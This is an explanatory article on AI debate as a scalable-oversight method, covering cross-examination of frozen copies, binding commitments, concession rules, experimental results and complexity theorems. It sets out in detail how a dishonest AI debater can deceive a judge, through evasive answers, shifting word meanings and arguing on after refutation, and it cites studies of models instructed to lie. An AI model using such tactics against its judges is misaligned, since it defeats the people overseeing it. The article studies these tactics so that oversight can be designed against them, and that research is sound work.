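# Cross-examination, binding commitments and concession rules in AI debate

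## How AI debate works and how its rules are tested

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people checking their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides which is right. The wider problem of supervising such systems is called scalable oversight. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, and those ratings stop being useful once raters can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones. In a debate, each system has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

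*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and in training a debater is rewarded only for winning. Because the reward does not depend directly on truth, the scheme relies on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds for a given judge and kind of question, a debater that trains against copies of itself should learn that false answers lose; otherwise, the same training rewards skilful deception. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be settled case by case.

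"AI Safety via Debate" uses a choice of holiday as its running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never hears most of what bears on the question, such as the beaches or the weather in February, because the debaters follow a single line of objection and reply. The judge assumes that each side made its best move at every turn, and so treats the outcome of that line as evidence about all the lines they left out.

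That assumption would let a weak judge settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is false, at least one of those two counts is false too. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. This narrowing is called recursion. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, and a judge limited to quick computations, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes). If the same judge instead checks a solution from a single adviser, it can settle only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe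 is much smaller. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and trained debaters do not play perfectly.

The argument also relies on three assumptions in the primes example. Alice must give a definite count for each half, "prime" must mean the same thing throughout, and the debate must end when the judge finds her wrong about the final number. In a debate conducted in ordinary language, a debater can avoid giving a definite answer, change what a word means, or keep arguing after being found wrong.

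### The tactics and the rules

A dishonest debater (one defending the wrong answer) can avoid refutation by not answering precisely. For example, the dishonest debater might have to deny that home-made cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. The honest debater asks what share of particles a cloth mask stops, and the dishonest debater replies, "Cloth masks offer meaningful protection in many settings." This reply doesn't commit the dishonest debater to anything that anyone could refute.

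Changing what a word meant is harder to spot. The dishonest debater first says that cloth masks are just as effective, and the judge takes this to be about filtering. When the honest debater produces filtration figures, the dishonest debater says that "effective" includes whether people are willing to wear them. Each statement is defensible under its own meaning of "effective", and a judge who does not compare the two will see no error.

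The last tactic is to keep arguing after being refuted. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to maintain that the animal is a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob soon runs out of stories, because Alice can reveal a pixel to the judge. Most questions have no comparable evidence to reveal, so Bob can keep inventing stories until the turns run out, leaving the judge with the impression that the question is still in dispute. Under the original design, a debater who switches arguments loses. If Alice had answered Bob's case for Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", the judge should have ruled for Bob. This rule works only if the judge notices the switch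 and applies the rule strictly.

Researchers have proposed four kinds of rule against these tactics. In cross-examination of a frozen copy, the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement, so the answers cannot be adjusted to fit what happened later. People at OpenAI worked on this in human debates in 2019. A binding commitment requires a debater to state a claim, definition or answer early and not change it afterwards. Under an inconsistency penalty, a debater loses points, or the whole debate, once its opponent shows that it has contradicted itself. A concession rule lets a debater admit that its opponent is right, about one objection or the entire question, and may reward it for doing so.

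The 2018 proposal required judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, dropped that rule from their debates between people.

### Plain debate against a single adviser

To judge what a rule adds, it helps to first compare debate without any such rules to a baseline. A judge working alone is a poor baseline because the debaters have often read something the judge has not, so almost any contact with them might help. Debate is therefore usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser talks to the judge without an opponent and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The judge hears from an informed party in both cases, and the main difference is whether an opponent responds.

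In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19, without any of the four rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. For each claim, it could cite from a pool of sources, some factual and some misinformation, that the judges could not open. The judges were 68 people recruited online, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each judge recorded a verdict and a confidence level, went through three rounds of argument with a chance to ask questions, and then gave a verdict again.

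| Condition | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, adviser right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy, adviser wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows pool figures that Rahman and colleagues give separately for judges who initially agreed with the consultant and judges who initially disagreed. These rows show that consultancy had no effect on average because judges followed the consultant, who was wrong half the time.

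The benefit varied with judges' prior views. Among judges with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptical judges improved under both, to 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, but the gap between the two methods was too small to rule out chance. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

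All the judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully chosen, which may account for part of debate's ten-point lead. Accuracy before the arguments was nearly the same in the two conditions, which suggests that the chosen judges did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments. Even with these possible advantages, they chose the wrong answer in three debates out of ten.

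Plain debate has done worse in other tests. Elasky and Nakasako had GPT-5-mini and the smaller open model Qwen3-8B debate coding tasks and visual puzzles before weaker judges from the same model families. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in 4 and won in 1. In one format, two GPT-5-mini debaters each defended their own solution to a coding task. The judge endorsed 90% of incorrect solutions after these debates, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw the solutions without arguments. The extra errors came mostly from cases in which both debaters were wrong. Seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections apparently persuaded the judge that one of them had to be right.

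The two experiments differ in too many ways for their results to cancel out. Rahman and colleagues used human judges and guaranteed that exactly one side was correct, whereas Elasky and Nakasako used small models as judges and let the debaters choose what to defend. Together, the experiments show that debate has no fixed level of accuracy that could serve as a baseline for measuring a rule.

### Measuring what a rule adds

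Testing a rule therefore requires an ablation, an experiment repeated with one feature removed. The same debaters argue the same questions before the same judges, once with the rule and once without, and the experimenter compares the share of wrong verdicts. Showing that debate with the rule beats consultancy is not enough, because debate may beat consultancy without the rule too. If the debates also get longer under the rule, the debates without it should get the same extra length, because judges may otherwise do better just from having more text.

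An AI judge can easily judge the same question with and without the rule, because a fresh run of the model has no memory of the previous one. A person would remember the question, so each human judge can instead see half the questions with the rule and half without, with the halves swapped for the next judge. This also deals with the practice problem in the COVID-19 study.

Judge accuracy can still mislead. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe an extreme case in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, in which an AI system chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be more than 90% accurate on these problems but would provide no oversight, because the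 judge would also believe a lie.

Their alternative is the agent score difference: the score a debater earns by arguing for the true answer, minus the score it would earn by arguing for the false one. In logarithmic form,

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a debater argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing a debater argue for that one instead. The two numbers come from two separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If the judge believes a truthful debater with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. Honesty pays, though not by much. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

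The COVID-19 figures allow a rough calculation of the same kind, using shares of verdicts as probabilities. Judges sided with a truthful consultant in 84% of sessions and with a lying one in 63%, which again gives about 0.29. In the debates, they sided with the honest debater 70% of the time and with the dishonest one 30%, which gives about 0.85. An honest adviser did better without an opponent, but having an opponent made lying far less likely to succeed, and training would act on that incentive.

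When two identical debaters have assigned sides and speak simultaneously, the agent score difference and the judge's score carry the same information, so counting wrong verdicts is enough. The two measures can diverge when debaters may choose a side or concede. Wrong verdicts might then fall because today's models tend to pick the right answer, even if a determined liar could deceive the judge just as easily as before. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the agent score difference also has a weakness, since the "liar" in such experiments is a model instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and it may lie less well than a system trained to win.

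Then there is the matter of how many debates an experiment needs. Suppose that judges give wrong verdicts in 25% of plain debates and that a rule brings this down to 15%, which would be a large effect. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting it (the power of the test) while accepting a 5% risk of announcing an effect where there is none. The standard approximation for the number of debates in each condition is

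n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.25 − 0.15)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that go with the 5% level and the 80% power. This comes to 247, and a slightly more exact formula gives 250. So the experiment needs about 250 debates with the rule and 250 without. If the rule only lowers wrong verdicts from 25% to 20%, the figure rises to about 1,100 per condition. The sceptical judges in the COVID-19 study supplied fewer than 225 sessions per condition, so a gap of 4.7 points there could easily have been real and gone undetected.

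These numbers assume independent debates. Several verdicts from one gullible judge provide less evidence than the same number from different judges, so reusing judges raises the number of debates needed. Debating the same questions with and without the rule can lower it. McNemar's test, which Elasky and Nakasako use for their paired comparisons, counts only the questions on which the verdict changed. If the rule corrected 12% of verdicts and made another 2% wrong, the net gain would be the same ten points, and about 110 questions, each debated both ways, would be enough to detect it. If the rule corrected 20% and made 10% wrong, the experimenter would need more than 230 questions.

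## Questioning frozen copies of a debater

### Why free argument failed

Cross-examination of frozen copies came out of a series of debates in which people stood in for AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from two disagreeing experts. The debater with the right answer had to be honest throughout.

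The team settled on puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the puzzles well, and even attentive judges found them confusing. The team avoided puzzles that nobody could explain. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos show exactly how the toy behaves, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily say why, so the honest debater had no real argument to make.

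At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before they saw any argument, and after they saw a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

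Barnes and colleagues then replaced statistical comparisons with a target. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most 10 minutes of reading and deciding, and participants to feel that dishonesty put a debater at a basic disadvantage. Checking a target is quicker than measuring a difference between two conditions, so the team could change its rules often. But the team no longer collected data that would show what a single rule contributed.

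The dishonest debaters did well by refusing to commit to definite answers. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked for an explanation, and added a new question to take control of the exchange. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Dishonest debaters also benefited when they were the ones who broke the problem into parts, because each of their later claims could then be true and still lead to the wrong answer.

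The team responded by making the debate recursive, so each round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before. This made it harder to change the subject but made ambiguity a bigger problem. A debater had 250 characters for an argument, and a judge focused on the final claim could easily miss that the same words had meant something else earlier.

Barnes and colleagues reduce this shift of meaning to a simple pattern. The dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. X is true but does not imply Y under a weak reading, and it implies Y but is false under a strong reading. They use the weak reading when the honest debater disputes X, and the strong reading when the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y. The judge can't just rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

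Barnes said on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that she first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She gave this up because an opponent can ask about anything, and nobody can write out answers to every possible question. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar device in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened next. A saved copy can answer whatever the opponent asks, so the debater doesn't have to prepare answers.

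### How the questioning works

When a debater finishes writing a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can question this copy later, for example to ask two rounds on what a phrase in the statement meant. The question and the answer are each limited to 200 characters. The copy has all the information the debater had on finishing the statement, but none from later in the debate.

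The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses none of the judge's time. The opponent can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show. The chosen question and answer take the place of an argument in the transcript, labelled with the debater who was questioned. Debaters can ask about a claim, an objection or an answer from earlier questioning, so they can also question a vague clarification.

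In effect, the rule defines the meaning of a statement as whatever its author would have said it meant if asked straight away. The copy cannot choose the more convenient meaning, because it doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater can attack the part of the argument that fails under that meaning. Otherwise, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a clear contradiction should decide the debate.

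Their example is the number of primes up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims nine. To reach nine, it says that five of them are no larger than 10, when only four are. The honest debater disputes this, so the dishonest debater must split the five into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", a phrase that may or may not include 5 itself.

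| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | "There are two" | Adding the three primes up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5, at most 10 | 7 | False | Counts each prime once |
| At least 5, at most 10 | 5 and 7 | True | Counts 5 twice |

The total is wrong under both meanings, but the dishonest debater can defend it by switching between them. If the honest debater objects that the range contains only one prime, the dishonest debater can say that 5 was included, and if the objection is that the two counts overlap, the dishonest debater can say that the range starts after 5.

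So before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime and shows the judge the copy's answer. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted both counts and objected to adding them together.

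An ordinary question would have worked as well here, because the honest debater asked it before revealing the objection. A frozen copy is more useful when the honest debater notices an ambiguity only after the dishonest debater has seen which objection is coming, or when an argument contains too many vague terms to clarify in advance.

Ambiguity of this kind came up in the physics debates. One question involved an iceberg containing a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. More of the ice is under water afterwards, but the ice and the bubble together took up just as much room below the waterline before the air escaped, so the water level does not change.

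The honest debater can ask a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If it refers to the ice alone, an increase does not show that the water will spill over. If it includes the air, the claim that the iceberg sinks lower is wrong, since the air has escaped. Without a copy to quote, the honest debater would have to explain to the judge that the phrase had changed meaning between two parts of the argument. Barnes and colleagues say this might work sometimes but did not seem reliable.

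### Asking more than once

A dishonest debater might try to avoid committing to a meaning by answering at random. In that case, as Barnes told Filan, the opponent can "just ask several times and see a contradiction". If each copy gives a damaging answer with probability q, and the copies answer independently, then the probability that at least one of n copies gives it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

since (1 − q)^n is the probability that every copy avoids it. For q = 0.5 and n = 5, this is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%.

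When a phrase has two possible readings, each reading makes a different part of the argument fail, and one of them must come up at least half the time. The honest debater can therefore make q at least 0.5 by attacking the part that fails under the more common reading. Showing a contradiction requires an example of each answer, and the probability of getting both from n copies is 1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n. At q = 0.5, this is about 94% with five copies and 99.8% with ten.

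The honest debater still has to know which reading is more common. Barnes and colleagues assume that it does, because the two debaters are copies of the same model. One reader of their report doubted this, arguing that two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and not know what the other had worked out. A reply suggested letting the debaters share activations (the intermediate results a model computes as it processes text) as well as the model itself, so that each can use what the other works out. For a single phrase, the honest debater could also ask the copy several times before choosing an objection, but this becomes impractical when an argument contains hundreds of terms that might matter.

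Repeated questioning can hurt honest debaters as well. A copy of an honest debater may misread a question or make a mistake, and an opponent who can ask ten times will pick the worst answer.

| Chance of a damaging answer from each copy | At least one in 5 | At least one in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% |

If an honest debater gives a bad answer one time in 20, an opponent who questions ten copies would get at least one bad answer in about 40% of debates. The 2019 rules let the questioner choose a single answer to show, so the judge would see the bad answer without the good ones. Telling the judge how many of the copies agreed would make such a slip much less damaging.

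Another reader asked about honest arguments that use a symbol in two ways, for example when x stands for 2 at first and for 4 later, after the debater has squared it. The reader thought showing the surrounding argument would probably resolve this, since an honest debater can say which value applies where.

The formula also fails if the copies' answers are not independent. If the wording of a question reveals which part of the argument is under attack, every copy can choose the reading that suits the debater, and asking again will produce the same answer. For example, "Is the air included, or only the ice?" reveals less than a question that mentions the water spilling over.

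### Replacing the copy with a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes. The simpler one is backtracking. Suppose Alice questions Bob about something he wrote in round two, and his answer surprises her. The debate returns to round two, Bob confirms how he will answer that question, and they replay the debate from there. Alice can now choose different objections. If a debate ends without backtracking, both debaters correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use. The effect is the same as if each had committed to those answers in advance.

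Backtracking relies on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep the debate going forever by repeatedly claiming to be surprised. Barnes and colleagues accept this because the human game only has to imitate a rule that AI systems would follow without relying on good faith. In *Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano ask debaters to tell each other as much as possible beforehand about how they intend to answer, which reduces the number of replays.

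The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice's and Bob's teammates leave the room before the debate starts. Alice and Bob can write notes explaining what they mean, which they can both read but the judge cannot. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit what happened later, she challenges him. Bob's teammate reads the debate and the notes up to the disputed statement, then answers the same question. Alice's teammate then reads the whole debate, sees both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's teammate. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team.

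If Bob has kept to his original meaning, the two answers should look alike, and Alice's teammate will do no better than a coin toss at telling them apart. Readers quickly pointed out that a losing team would benefit from a coin toss. If Alice thinks she has a 30% chance of convincing the judge, a baseless challenge raises her chance of winning to 50%, even if a wrong guess means she loses the debate. One comment called this a fatal flaw and said that a team should have almost no chance of winning with a baseless challenge.

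Cancelling the challenge when the two answers match would prevent some of these undeserved wins, but information would still leak. The challenging side's teammate has read the whole debate, while the other teammate has read only part of it. A dishonest debater who needs to choose between two conflicting answers could call a challenge just to let a teammate see which one to give. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, the dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from calling one.

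A commenter proposed a version without guessing. Alice asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, Bob answers it, and Bob's teammate answers it from the notes up to that round. Alice wins if the answers differ. The commenter also noted that Alice could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest teammates might well disagree, and gave harder versions of the question about a tree falling in a forest as an example.

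The replies defended the original guess as a way of telling real differences from harmless ones. If Bob says "dog" and his teammate says "canine", a person can see whether the difference matters. One reply compared Bob to someone in a word-guessing game who keeps changing the secret word to fit all the clues given so far. Asking his teammate to read the word from the notes would expose him, but asking only whether the notes contain a word might not, since the teammate could guess that the answer should be yes.

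Two teammates could also agree to answer yes to everything. One suggestion was to ask one teammate whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not, so that two yeses would contradict each other. The commenter who had proposed yes-or-no questions replied that Alice could instead word her question so that a yes helped her own case.

In Barnes and Christiano's later version of team debate, when Alice has a question about an earlier statement, Bob's teammate reads the debate up to that statement and answers in Bob's place. Bob therefore has a reason to leave clear notes. Alice can't win by guessing, and she can't use a challenge to inform her own teammate. If a question is very obscure, Bob's teammate could still give an answer that Bob would not have given, even if both are honest.

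Real copies would also remove the problems of guessing and leaked information, since no teammates are involved. Obscure questions would remain a problem, because copies of an honest model may answer them differently. Prediction would also remain a problem. One reader noted that Bob's teammate might foresee where the debate would go and match Bob's answer, and a capable AI system could try the same thing when it writes its original statement.

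### Evasive answers and unstable play

The dilemma assumes that the copy gives a definite answer. Suppose the honest debater asks whether claim C is true, and the copy replies that C "is framed in the wrong way". This reply doesn't commit the dishonest debater to C or contradict anything. Barnes and colleagues argue that the dishonest debater can then no longer rely on C, because if C later appears in their argument, the honest debater can show the judge the earlier refusal to endorse it. If the copy evades the iceberg question, they suggest rephrasing the question to address the copy's complaint, then quoting the new reply if it is also evasive.

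This should work against a debater who needs C to win. The outcome is less clear when the question really is badly framed, because an honest debater would also refuse to answer, and the judge may not know enough physics to tell the two apart. Barnes and colleagues think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule. They also worry that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay or confuse matters until the debate ends in a draw. In an obfuscated argument, where neither debater can find the faulty step, the honest debater will not know what to ask.

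A more theoretical worry is that training may have no equilibrium to settle into. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own, and Barnes and colleagues suspect that debate with frozen copies has none. The rule gives a debater a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent, but its own copies must still agree with one another. Since the opponent is also a copy, anything that lets the copies coordinate is likely to let the opponent predict them.

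They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must play the same move or lose, and they cannot secretly agree on a move. If a team always plays rock, the other team will learn to play paper. If teammates choose at random to avoid this, they match only a third of the time, so they usually lose. Whatever strategy one team adopts, the other can respond in a way that gives the first team a reason to change.

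A dishonest debater has more reason to be unpredictable than an honest one, which usually loses nothing when its opponent can predict its answers. Training might therefore settle on honesty, with only the losing strategies continuing to change. But it might also produce debaters that keep changing how they answer questions, which would make the judge's decisions a poor guide to which debater was right. Barnes and colleagues expected "strange and/or unstable behaviour" but did not train any debaters to test this.

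### Results with people and language models

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and that it looked promising in several examples. They do not report how many debates they ran with it or how often judges were right, and do not say that they reached their 90% target. Most of the testing was internal, and Barnes played both sides in one of the debates they describe. She told Filan that the work involved having people play the game strategically and changing the rules when dishonesty worked, and that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for it.

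The human debates also couldn't test the rule itself. Any benefit the team saw must have come from a substitute that depended on the debaters' cooperation. Barnes and colleagues say that they had not tested the original team version.

Barnes and Christiano describe a better way of selecting judges. They recruited judges online and accepted those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, to find careful readers who were not physicists. By then the team had also added other rules, including a small deduction from a debater's score for choosing which claim to pursue and a way to dispute an argument's overall implication. *Debate update* lists cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity but does not compare debates with and without it.

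Barnes told Filan that she thought the team had fixed the ambiguity problem by changing the rules. She had watched many of these debates, so her opinion is a good reason to test the rule. But it is weak evidence of how many wrong verdicts the rule would prevent, particularly against debaters who had practised getting round it.

Testing it would be much easier with language models. An experimenter can question a model as it was in round two by giving the same model the transcript up to the end of that round, any private notes it had written by then, and the question. Questioning ten copies means generating only ten short answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) calls cross-examination of independent copies a natural idea for language-model debaters, but supports it with a theorem about formal models rather than an experiment.

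No published experiment appears to compare language-model debates with and without frozen copies. Later studies have mostly varied other things. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) lets the judge question the debaters during the debate, when they can fit their answers to everything said so far. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares full debates with consultancy and with debates that stop after the critic's opening statement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters argue for three rounds and are instructed to stay consistent with their assigned answer.

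The nearest evidence comes from outside debate. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model questions another over several turns about a factual claim it has made, looking for inconsistent answers. This substantially improved the detection of factual errors. The result suggests that false claims tend to come with inconsistent answers, which supports one part of the case for cross-examination. But the questioned model had made a mistake and was not trying to win an argument. A dishonest debater would know in advance which claims were false and could prepare a consistent story around them.

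*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) comes closer to that situation because it tested models instructed to lie. After a model had lied and repeated the lie, the experimenters tried distracting it with three or four unrelated questions, telling it that it could stop lying, or asking it questions about lying. They then repeated the original question or asked whether it had lied. Models that had not been reasoning step by step sometimes gave the true answer when asked the original question again, but none of the tactics got a model to admit that it had lied. A user who didn't know the truth would have two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. In a debate, the honest debater could show both answers to the judge as evidence that the opponent was unreliable.

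These questions came later in the same conversation, so the models' context included their earlier answers and everything the user had asked since. The experiment shows that lying models from 2023 could be inconsistent, but not whether a frozen copy would be easier to catch. Newer models may also keep to a false story more reliably.

A direct test would compare three versions of the same debates: one without questions, one with questions to the opponent in its current state, and one with questions to a frozen copy. If questioning frozen copies prevented no more wrong verdicts than ordinary questions did, there would be little reason to save them. The dishonest debaters would also have to be good at exploiting ambiguous language, because frozen copies can make little difference in debates where nobody tries to change the meaning of a term.

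## What cross-examination achieves in formal models

### From PSPACE to NEXP

No published experiment has tested frozen copies, so the case for them rests largely on theorems. In the first, Barnes and Christiano state that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP when the two debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is limited to quick computations.

A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows no faster than a power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question of n characters. A problem is in NEXP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, roughly 2^n steps. The proof itself can be exponentially long. For example, the question might be whether a set of patterned tiles can cover a floor of a million by a million squares so that touching edges always match. The question fits in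 a few lines, but a plan of the floor would list a trillion tiles. Every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP, and most computer scientists believe that NEXP is larger, though nobody has proved it.

The extra power comes from handling things too large to write out for the judge. Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a program that runs for 2^40 steps (about a trillion) and uses a trillion bits of memory. As with the primes, they can repeatedly halve the dispute. The dishonest debater states what the memory holds at the midpoint, the honest debater says which half contains a mistake, and after 40 rounds they disagree about a single step. This works when the memory is small, because the dishonest debater has to write out the midpoint in full. A trillion bits won't fit in a transcript, so the dishonest debater instead gives a description that many different memories would match.

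The honest debater can handle one vague midpoint between two exact states. After another round or two, however, the descriptions of the start (X) and end (Z) of the disputed stretch may be as vague as that of the midpoint (Y). No reading of Y both follows from X and leads to Z, but an enormous number do one or the other, so the dishonest debater can choose whichever reading suits the half under dispute. The honest debater could ask about individual bits of Y, but the transcript is long enough for only a few such questions, and the answers would leave most readings open.

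Copies saved at the start of the debate take away this freedom. The honest debater can ask one of them for bit 7,012 of the memory after step 2^39. The copy has no information about which half is in dispute, so its answer can't depend on that. Suppose that for every bit at every step, more than half of the copies' answers agree. These majority answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. The record ends in the wrong output, so at least one step in it must be wrong. The honest debater steers the halving towards that step, where the judge can read the few bits that matter. If the dishonest debater gives one of those bits a different value from the record, the honest debater asks several of the original copies for it and shows the judge the contradiction.

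The same questions work for the tiled floor. Each copy says which tile goes in a given square, and the honest debater shows the judge two neighbouring tiles that don't match.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that the honest debater knows how the copies would answer about each of a trillion bits after each of a trillion steps, and can find the one place where those answers are inconsistent.

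### One mistake in a written record

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, removes the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power, even if the dishonest debater has it. A debate is "doubly efficient" if the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less.

In one definition of debate with cross-examination, both debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate with each other. The judge can also read only selected parts of the transcript.

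In the basic protocol, Alice claims that a procedure gives the answer yes and writes out every step. Bob carries out the procedure himself, then shows the judge a step he says Alice got wrong and the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads those entries and checks only that step. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't. The procedure may be a computer program or a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some steps may require human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract means what its author intended.

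Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also give a halving protocol without cross-examination, so their theorems allow a direct comparison. In the table, T is the number of steps in the procedure, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question put to a human. All entries omit constant factors.

| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Work for an honest debater | T log T | T log T |
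| Work for the judge | S log T | l log T |
| Human judgements | A fixed number | A fixed number |

For a procedure with a billion steps that uses a million bits of memory and asks people questions 1,000 bits long, the judge's work comes to about 30 million units without cross-examination and 30,000 with it. The halving protocol requires the judge to check a full snapshot of the memory in every round, while cross-examination lets the judge read only the entries relevant to one step.

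This protocol uses only the part of the definition that lets the judge look up single entries in a record too long to read. No copy answers questions. Alice can't change her argument because she has already written it all down, so the protocol is closer to a binding commitment than to questioning frozen copies. A reader of Barnes and Christiano had suggested something similar, in which each debater writes a detailed argument beforehand and the other quotes short passages from it. The reply was that this would work, but only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full. The 2023 theorems have the same limit, since they cover only reasoning that a person could have checked by reading every step, given enough time.

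Having an opponent matters here because some of the steps depend on human judgement. Complexity theorists have methods for checking the work of a single untrusted adviser with very little computation. One theorem lets the checker read just three bits of a suitably encoded proof. But these methods require a precise mathematical definition of every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the main theorems are false in general when a computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. An opponent who points to the faulty step avoids this problem, because the judge can then ask a person about that step alone.

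### Uncertain human judgements

People disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so a second version of the protocol treats each human judgement as random. Suppose the task is to review research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice now gives the probability that a human rater would call a particular study flawed, say 3/4, instead of saying that it is flawed.

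The debaters then use that probability to settle whether the study counts as flawed. Each asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The study counts as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can rig it. The copies do nothing else in the protocol, and a version that the researchers checked by computer replaces them with an outside source of random numbers.

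Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then collects r human judgements about that step alone and compares the result with Alice's figure. Alice loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record decides it. The two quantities are

d = 150K, rounded up

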